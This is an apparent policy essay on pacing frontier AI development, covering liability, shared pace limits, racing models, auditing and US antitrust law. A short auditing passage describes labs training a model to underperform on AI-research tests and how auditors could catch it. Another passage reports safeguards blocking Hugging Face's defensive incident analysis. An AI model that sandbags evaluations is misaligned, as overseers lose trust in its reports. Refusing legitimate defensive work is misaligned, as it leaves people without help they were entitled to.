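Weil (2024), who favours liability more strongly than most, concedes in *The limits of liability* that winner-take-all races may distort the market in ways that charging for risk doesn't fully capture. He also describes a lab that publishes details of how it trained a model. Lagging labs use them to catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. He thinks the link between the publication and any resulting harm is too indirect for a court to hold the first lab responsible. Partial publication could therefore speed up the race, even though full and immediate publication slows it in Gan's model.

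Foreign labs are a more practical problem. A foreign lab is liable if its model injures people in the United States, but Weil notes that a judgment is hard to enforce if the lab has few assets there. In the example, an American lab that waits the month still expects to pay $1bn for the remaining 2% risk. A foreign rival with an equally dangerous model and no assets that an American court can seize pays none of that, so it can charge customers less. If American liability became heavy enough, AI development might move abroad. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments, but governments competing over AI would have to let foreign courts punish their own companies.

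How much this matters depends partly on how far behind the foreign labs are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis that found Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up instead of six. American labs could probably keep their lead despite the month's delay in the example, but they couldn't stay ahead of a follower moving at full speed if liability stretched an 18-month takeoff to 37 months or more.

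Slowing down at home can also increase the risk worldwide. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country's labs safer but raises the global chance of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when both have very capable models. A charge on hazard would probably do the same, because three-quarters of the hazard in an 18-month takeoff comes in the last three months. A common rule that covers only American labs can have this weakness too.

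Liability has even less influence over governments. Many are immune from lawsuits, and Weil expects officials to respond more to political pressure than to damages. If the Chinese or US government took over its country's leading labs, the threat of large damages would do little to slow them.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, argues that remedies such as liability need an authority with power over every competitor, and that none exists worldwide. He proposes a voluntary organisation that would help labs share computing power and data. It would charge them a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speed-up, and spend the money on making AI safer. Labs would join if they gained more from cooperating than they paid. But the fee applies only to the extra speed from cooperation, so a lab that raced on its own would pay nothing.

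## How a shared limit on pace would work and when it would hold

A racing lab may be willing to slow down if its rivals do too. Someone then has to decide what to limit, and each lab needs a way to tell whether the others are complying.

### What to limit, and who would enforce it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps, which he says needn't happen strictly in order. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can examine how the lab trains a model as well as the finished product. Similarly, banks already have government supervisors working in their offices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that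 it can be verified.

He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He believes a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. By November, Amodei was proposing a federal law that includes both pacing and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

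The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is more specific about the limits. It assumes that the federal government enforces them, and it offers four options.

| Rule | Example | What an inspector must check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody is training or improving a model | Labs can stockpile data for later training |
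| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | What each workload is for | Safety research can also advance capabilities |
| Old models only for AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the researchers use | Someone must define what counts as helping with research |
| Ceiling on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself | Assessors may be wrong or biased |

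The minimum shares would leave 5% of computing power for capability research. The lab would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety research, to avoid arguments about what counts. A lab that hid capability research in its safety share would then be giving it to competitors. Even so, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research would. It suggests starting with a safety share low enough that little would be lost if labs misused all of it.

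A constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The rule about old models does more to slow the later stages, when mistakes are more dangerous and the available AI is more useful for safety research. It is the same kind of rule as the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants from Congress, but its wait is at least three times as long.

The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best option in principle. Independent assessors would judge each company's plans, often by examining its safety case (a documented argument that the plans are safe enough). A lab with a strong case could advance quickly, and labs would have a reason to choose safer methods even if these used more computing power. However, a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit on computing power that applied equally to everyone. In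 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also doubts that a law can make risk reports hard to game. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework for California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

The example ceiling of 1% is also very high. Three labs that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% after 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

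### A ceiling and a deadline can conflict

A government that sets a risk ceiling will probably also want to limit how long it delays its labs, because a foreign rival might overtake them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the government may be unable to meet both limits. Whether it can depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

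Gan again uses the scenario in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. The government promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of about 1% and to delay no capability by more than 12 months. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the lab has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.

If the lab spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months. The whole job would take 17.2 months, allowing for rounding, and the lab has at most 30. So it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as the scenario assumes. The minimum is probably higher, because the lab also has to develop the model in those 30 months.

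One plan that can work is for the lab to spend a year only on safety research and then follow its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so research that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth, and the lab can keep using the rest for safety. This plan needs safety research to be roughly 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would get nothing for the first two years, but over five years they would lose only 13% of the value of the lab's services.

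If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the government has to either raise the ceiling on risk or let the rival catch up. A pacing law should specify in advance which the government will do. Minimum shares of computing power avoid this conflict only because they don't limit the level of risk.

The extra safety research doesn't have to delay new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking the computing power for it from customers instead of from capability research. If customers gave up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, and the lab did most of the extra safety work early, the risk would fall from 75% to 51%. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more, for the same loss of services.

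That trade-off could appeal to a government that fears losing its lead, though the model includes only one lab. In Gan's model of three competing labs, requiring more safety research made them race harder, so the benefit might be smaller without a limit on capability research too.

### When two firms would slow down by themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-maximizing firms would limit their own pace without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below that level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

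A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. The calculation is easiest if the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ* and the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* and run no risk. With a discount rate of *r*, each firm's future profits are then worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

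times its current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow faster but may end at any moment, and the multiple is

*R* = 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is worth more to both firms if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that *α* is 0.6 a year, *β* is 0.4, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3. Pacing is then worth five years of current profit, regardless of the hazard.

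| Hazard per year | What the firms can settle into | Example: value of racing, in years of profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.1 | Only racing | 6.7, if the hazard is 0.05 |
| From 0.1 to 0.3 | Racing or pacing | 3.3, if the hazard is 0.2 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* = 0.3 | Only pacing | 2.0, if the hazard is 0.4 |

When the hazard is below 0.1, the firms prefer to race for the extra profit, even though racing may destroy them both. Between 0.1 and 0.3, both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Above 0.3, a firm that is ahead would rather hold back for a while, even if its rival always races, because the leader alone determines how dangerous the frontier is. Always racing is therefore no longer a stable strategy.

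The middle range exists because firms take business from each other. Its width is (1 − *g*)*β*, or 0.2 in the example, so it grows as a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits. In this range, an agreement can work without anyone to enforce it. Both firms pace until one breaks the agreement, and then both race forever. Below this range, the firms wouldn't want to make the agreement.

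Starting late makes pacing harder. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader gives up a lot of growth by waiting for safety to catch up and remains exposed to disaster in the meantime, so it may keep racing even when the hazard is high. Amodei's account of the summer's incidents suggests that labs may already be past the threshold, though nobody can say by how much. Faster safety progress and a lower discount rate both make pacing easier.

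Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits. They remark in a footnote that firms that internalise any of society's losses would find it easier to pace. In the invented example, the firms race when the hazard is 0.08 a year. If a disaster cost each firm an extra amount equal to half its value, the firms would act as if the hazard were 0.12, and pacing would become possible. Each firm would have to pay this extra amount before the disaster, as in Gan's model of the race.

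### Cheating in secret

A lab can use a model internally for months before outsiders learn how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, so a firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later.

Whether labs can sustain pacing depends on the hazard and on the lag before they find out about cheating. With the invented figures and a hazard of 0.11 a year, they can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than about three months. The limit is six months if the hazard is 0.12, and 15 months if it is 0.15. Labs that are only just willing to pace therefore need to find out about cheating quickly. At hazards of 0.3 or more, pacing can hold whatever the lag, but racing together is always possible too.

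Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag from months to days. But evaluators who report only to the lab they inspect don't reassure its rivals. Someone has to tell each lab whether the others are keeping to the limit, though not how their models work.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access could check how a lab uses its computing power. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might even be sufficient. The auditors would have to watch for several tricks:

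- A lab could pay another company to generate training data with the lab's own model, and count this as serving a customer.
- It could train on records of its customers' use.
- It could train a model to do badly on tests of its ability to do AI research.

The AI Futures Project would ban the first two outright. It expects auditors to catch the third by training the model further on research tasks and searching the lab's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

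The evaluators now entering the labs seem to have less access than this would require. Thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1bn over five years, and Accenture may hesitate to report a client that pays it that much.

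Evaluators also can't stop a project. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that in most labs an outsider can only ask, warn or publish. They want labs to begin by publishing who can halt a project, and how long a system takes to build compared with how long it takes to check. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop a project, and a law would make the arrangement permanent.

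The power to fine a lab that cheats, or to stop its training run, matters because the penalty for cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a return to racing, which endangers everyone. A fine or a stopped run would deter cheating without restarting the race. A threat to race also works badly if labs misjudge each other. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a lab set its own speed limit but drop it if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Each lab is likely to think itself the more cautious one, so labs could use this exception so often that the limits would have little effect.

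### Countries outside the agreement

A limit that covers only American labs can't last long. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American labs halted, so a domestic limit could gain at most about a year.

The AI Futures Project still thinks a domestic limit is worthwhile, because China might follow and the United States could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. American labs also can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. If they race to build a very powerful model and China steals it, they have no lead. By slowing down while they improve their security, they might end up further ahead.

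An international agreement could gain years or even decades, but verifying it would be much harder. A government can tamper with monitoring equipment or hide a data centre, which most companies would not risk. The AI Futures Project therefore wants devices that monitor network traffic in data centres, as well as early action to prevent unmonitored computing power from growing. A long agreement also creates a new danger, because chips that labs are barred from using for capability research would accumulate, and development could suddenly become extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

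Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 1987 precedent for checking a rival, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. AI is harder to inspect in one respect, because counting the chips in a building doesn't show what they are computing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei himself considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. For now, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

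### Not knowing where the danger begins

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know where the safety threshold is, but real labs don't. Experiments about climate change suggest that this uncertainty alone could ruin an agreement.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put players into groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips in total, everyone lost €15.

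Suppose a group is about to give exactly 150 chips, which is the threshold. A player who holds back one €1 chip gains 95 cents and loses €15, so holding back makes no sense. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss. They also cooperated well when they knew the threshold but were unsure how large the loss would be.

Cooperation collapsed in another version, where the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with each number equally likely. Holding back a €1 chip then raised the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which cost the player 15 cents on average, plus the 5-cent payment. The player came out 80 cents ahead, but the other nine lost 20 cents each, so the group was €1 worse off.

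With these payoffs, holding back a chip stops being profitable once uncertainty about the threshold narrows to a range of fewer than about 16 chips (€15 ÷ 16 + 5 cents is roughly €1). Barrett and Dannenberg later tested such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Better measurements of AI risk might therefore have little effect on the labs for years, and then suddenly make an agreement possible.

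Labs are in a worse position than these players, who knew the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know how likely each threshold was. It also found that groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. Anthropic's six-week delay could be such a signal. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of this research, concludes that even an uncertain threshold is better than none.

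A pacing rule can partly avoid the problem by setting an artificial limit, such as a 90-day wait. Everyone can see whether a lab waited 90 days, even if nobody knows whether that is long enough. But breaking the limit does no harm by itself, so a regulator has to penalize labs that break it.

Scientists have kept to such a limit before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that some of these experiments could spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. Although nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier.

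Conditions were much easier than they are for AI. The moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. The researchers competed for credit, but they had no customers to lose, and many depended on public funding that a violation might have put at risk. The case shows that competitors can observe a short, narrow pause under uncertainty, but it is weak evidence of whether companies worth over a trillion dollars would observe a long one.

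### Whose losses set the pace

If the labs choose the limit themselves, they may set too fast a pace even if they all keep to the agreement. In the invented example, two firms facing a hazard of 0.08 a year would value racing at 5.6 years of profit and pacing at 5, so they would agree to race even if they trusted each other completely. After ten years of racing, the chance of a disaster would be about 55%. The firms would accept this risk because they count only their own profits, while most of the loss would fall on people who have no say in the agreement.

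Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's plan on similar grounds. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei partly agrees, and Thezvi quotes him as saying that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

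A government could choose a slower pace that takes the public's losses into account. But it would still depend on the labs for much of its information, and embedded evaluators would help with this only if they reported to the government as well as to the labs. A government may also have its own reasons to hurry, as Trump's refusal shows.

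## Antitrust law and the risk of a cartel

If the US government won't limit the pace of AI development, the labs could agree on a limit themselves. That agreement might well be illegal under US antitrust law, even if the labs were sincere about safety.

### Why a joint slowdown can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They usually use the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are so reliably harmful that courts treat them as illegal per se, which means condemning them without this weighing.

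A joint slowdown looks a lot like restricting output. If three labs promise not to release a better model before June, their customers keep paying for older models until then, and none of the three competes to offer a better one.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) assesses several versions of a scheme in which labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table combines these assessments with his view of sharing safety research.

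| What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Share safety findings or test each other's models | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Pause independently | Low, because Section 1 requires an agreement |
| Sign a contract to pause whenever any member's model fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each promise the same auditor to pause whenever it reports a failure at any lab | Fairly high, with a better argument for the rule of reason |
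| Pause because a law requires it | None |

With a shared auditor, the labs sign no agreement with each other, but a failed test at one lab still stops work at its competitors. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason. Courts have applied this standard to sports leagues, whose teams have to agree on rules before they can play. Courts are also sometimes reluctant to condemn a type of agreement they have never seen.

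Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have trouble with a 1978 Supreme Court decision, National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing for jobs on price, and the society argued that engineers who undercut each other would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider this argument. A defendant can try to show that its agreement helps competition, but it can't argue that competition itself is harmful, because only Congress can decide that an industry needs less of it.

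The argument for pacing resembles the engineers' argument, since it says that competition makes labs careless. Labs could defend joint testing more easily than pacing, because customers want models that behave predictably and better tests improve the product. Holland & Knight points out that a court would view a promise to fund safety research together, while each lab sets its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. But funding research together would not stop labs from racing for the lead.

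If Congress required the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants, labs could all obey it without breaking antitrust law, but three labs that privately agreed on the same wait would be taking a serious legal risk. Labs can also lobby for such a law together, because the Sherman Act generally doesn't cover joint appeals to government.

### Sharing findings and asking permission

Labs can already warn each other about many dangers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. A 2015 statute exempted some of this sharing from antitrust law. According to an article on Mondaq, the 2014 statement is a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and misuse, but it doesn't settle whether labs can coordinate their pace or release dates.

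A lab that discovers a way around its model's safeguards could tell its competitors how the method works. It should be more careful about telling them that the repair will delay its next release until March, because competitors who know each other's plans can slow down together without signing an agreement. The boundary between safety information and commercially sensitive information isn't always clear. Felstead notes that a lab testing a rival's unreleased model may learn commercially sensitive information from the model itself.

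The same caution applies to evaluators who check a pacing agreement. An evaluator who tells the labs only whether each of them has kept to the limit would reveal much less than one who shares their training schedules.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Joint red-teaming would probably qualify. However, the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or supply of the members' products. Felstead reads this exclusion as applying to development pauses, and suggests amending the act to protect pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

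Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating how it would probably respond to a proposed collaboration. This could be fairly quick and wouldn't require legislation. But the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who can bring their own antitrust cases. Courts may find the agencies' views persuasive but don't have to follow them.

Triple damages could make even a worthwhile agreement unattractive. In the example of the month's delay, a lab that always paid for its harms gained $300m from waiting if its rivals waited too. If its customers proved that the joint delay had cost them $100m, the lab would owe them $300m and gain nothing. By contrast, a victim of a careless release can ordinarily recover no more than she lost, and often can't recover anything.

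Customers have already sued four AI companies, though they haven't proved their claims. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the September case, in which the plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paid subscribers. SpaceXAI is Musk's company, formerly xAI. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*, the plaintiffs treat the leaders' calls for a slowdown as an unlawful agreement and argue that binding safety rules should come from governments.

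The plaintiffs' case looks difficult to prove on the public facts. Executives who say they favour pacing haven't necessarily agreed to do it, and Altman's promise to match Anthropic concerned evaluators, not speed. Google also released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, which would be odd if it had conspired to slow development. The case could become stronger if the plaintiffs obtain records of any private talks.

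A recent ruling suggests that slower innovation is hard to sue over. Michigan accused four oil companies and their trade association of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. A federal court dismissed the case because most of the alleged harms were too indirect, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). The court found little legal support for the claim about lost innovation, and thought higher energy prices were too remote from a conspiracy that allegedly began decades earlier. AI subscribers have a more direct claim because they buy from the labs. But if other courts follow the Michigan ruling, private lawsuits will do little to protect the public from a real AI cartel.

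### Two groups of car makers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had been researching these together since the 1950s, when smog in Los Angeles was a serious problem, and had agreed to share their patents royalty-free. The department alleged that they had also agreed to install new devices only on a common date and not to compete in publicising them, which would have prevented any company from gaining customers by inventing a cleaner car first.

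The complaint gave examples of the resulting delays. The companies allegedly could have fitted a device to control crankcase fumes to cars across the country for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963. In 1964 they told California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. Under state law, controls became compulsory once California approved at least two devices. That June it approved four, all from independent manufacturers. The car makers then announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models after all.

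The case ended in a settlement in October 1969, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The court order barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license the relevant patents to others without royalties.

In the more recent European case, the European Commission found in July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had illegally limited competition over cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies admitted what they did. Their cars injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Using more fluid can remove more pollution, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

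The companies met regularly to discuss the technology. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the sizes of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much fluid their cars would use. Each company could then be confident that its rivals wouldn't try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology was available. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502m and BMW about €373m. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727m because it had revealed the cartel.

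This was the Commission's first cartel decision based entirely on limiting technical development, with no price fixing or division of the market. The Commission accepted some of the cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add the fluid.

Both cases show the danger of letting AI labs negotiate a technical pace in private. Engineers have good reasons to meet, but a meeting about doing something better can easily produce an agreement to do less. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly and develop common safety standards, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. Suppose they settle on a minimum of 30 days of testing. A lab that would have tested for 60 days to win cautious customers might now stop at 30, knowing that its rivals will too.

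California's experience also shows why a regulator needs information from outside the group. The state learned that exhaust controls could be ready sooner because independent companies had built them. If the leading labs all told Congress that a safety measure would take three years, Congress would want to hear from someone who hadn't taken part in their discussions.

Unlike the car makers, who delayed equipment that protected other people, labs in a pacing agreement would delay models that endanger others. A cartel's interest in restricting output could therefore make AI safer. In Gan's model, the common rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6% is the one that maximizes the labs' joint profit. But labs would also save money by agreeing to spend less on safety, and most of the harm could fall on outsiders. The car-maker cases are strong evidence against letting labs choose their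 safety standards together, but weaker evidence against limiting how quickly they develop new capabilities.

### Little support for an exemption

American antitrust officials have mostly told the labs to work within existing law. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has been the most hostile to an exemption. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because they are asking for barriers against new competitors. He said this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set federal AI policy.

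Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has been more open to helping. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. Woodward offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, and said in mid-September that none had asked.

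By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. A waiver that lets labs discuss dangers is much easier to justify than one that lets them agree on release dates.

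Not all the labs think they need a waiver even to talk to each other. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one. The three had also cooperated earlier in the year against Chinese companies copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that when the acting antitrust chief at the time was asked about that cooperation in April, he said only that his division monitored such things.

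Two officials from the Biden administration agree that the labs don't need special treatment. Lina Khan points out that existing laws have no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, told The Verge's Decoder podcast that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security, and that AI firms don't have to coordinate to deliver safe products. This last claim is true of ordinary defects, which a lab can fix by itself, but it is less convincing for the month's delay, because a lab that waits alone loses its customers.

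In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the country has better leadership. A government supervisor could make such talks safer, for example by controlling the agenda and barring discussion of release dates. But supervision doesn't automatically make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved.

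The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether labs should get special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption, and that the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would still help. The summary does not count the answers, so it is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

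One respondent warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred government regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lack the right incentives. A third cited the Professional Engineers decision and doubted that the agencies could lawfully trade competition for safety at all. That respondent still wanted guidance, since the agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. If the doubt is justified, though, only Congress can authorise a real slowdown.

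Congress sometimes considers antitrust exemptions. In late September the Senate voted 77 to 22 for one covering college sports. An exemption for AI would be harder to write because there is no agreement yet on how long a pause should last or what should end it.

The agencies have been slow to replace even their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines, issued in 2000, normally protected a research venture if at least three other independent efforts could replace it. A pact covering most frontier labs would probably fail that test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on a new version. By late November they didn't appear to have published it, or any guidance on AI safety.

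### Would a limit protect the leaders?

The American Conservative argues that pacing would amount to a cartel for Anthropic and other established labs. It says these labs lose money because each has to spend heavily to keep up, and that a common limit would let them all spend less without fear of being overtaken.

That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the safety argument is insincere. Labs that don't have to keep up with each other can spend less and take fewer risks. An agreement that made every member worse off would be very hard to sustain without government enforcement.

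The magazine also compares Amodei's plan with American railway cartels, which on its account lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly offer discounts. Like cartels, pacing agreements collapse if members can cheat in secret. Evaluators who check whether a lab is training a model too soon would be useful to a cartel trying to delay better products. This is another reason to have the evaluators also report to a public authority, and to keep prices and customer plans out of what they share.

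Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, objects to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Rules can also favour large companies because the cost of compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. An audit that costs $50m a year would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $500m, but 0.1% at one earning $50bn.

A limit on capability could have the opposite effect if it applies only to the most advanced labs, because it would slow them while smaller companies continue. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in 12 months if the leader stops completely. So the leaders could make more money for a while and still lose their lead. Requiring every lab to spend the same share of its computing power on safety would also burden a small company less than requiring the same expensive audit of every lab.

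But helping followers catch up isn't good for safety unless the limit covers them once they reach the frontier. In Gan's model of competing labs, more competitors make the race riskier. If a government exempted smaller companies permanently, more labs would eventually be racing at the frontier, some of them outside the rule. It would do better to base the exemption on the capability of their models and apply the limit as they approach the leaders.

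Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. A company can't recall one after publishing it, so a strict safety rule might stop companies from releasing the most capable open models. That would remove some of the cheapest competition to Anthropic and OpenAI. The American Conservative suspects that this is the real purpose of the proposals, though it offers no direct evidence.

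The magazine gives a good example of what the public could lose. After the July attack, Hugging Face couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyse what had happened because the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. If a pacing rule leaves only a few companies able to offer the best models, the government will also have to make sure that people can use those models to defend their own computers.

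## Liability alone, a shared limit alone, or both

Most dangerous industries face both lawsuits and safety rules. A drug company has to test a new medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue if it harms them. Yet Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) point out in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that economists long treated the two as substitutes and usually advised governments to choose whichever cost less to run. Which one suits frontier AI depends on the kind of harm, and on whether labs can wait without falling too far behind rivals that don't.

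### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with rules that apply before any accident. He bases the choice on four things:

- whether the company or the government knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more than officials do. Rules work better when the company couldn't pay for the harm it caused or victims rarely sue, because the company has to obey them either way. Liability is often cheaper to administer, since courts get involved only after an accident, while inspectors also visit companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell thinks governments already broadly follow this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the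 courts and regulating serious threats to health and the environment.

| Harm | Who knows the risk | Could the lab pay? | Could victims sue and win? | What the tests favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury to one user | Mostly the lab | Yes | Sometimes | Liability |
| Cyberattack costing $10bn | The lab and security agencies each know part of it | The richest labs could | Many couldn't | Both |
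| Disaster costing $300bn | Nobody has much evidence | Probably not | Yes, but they couldn't collect it all | Mainly rules |
| Irreversible loss of control | Nobody, though labs know most | No | No | Rules |

Officials can't write a rule for every conversation with a chatbot. A lab can afford the damages for one user's injury, and the user's family usually knows which chatbot was involved. Causation is hard to prove, but a regulator choosing safeguards would be just as unsure about what causes the harm.

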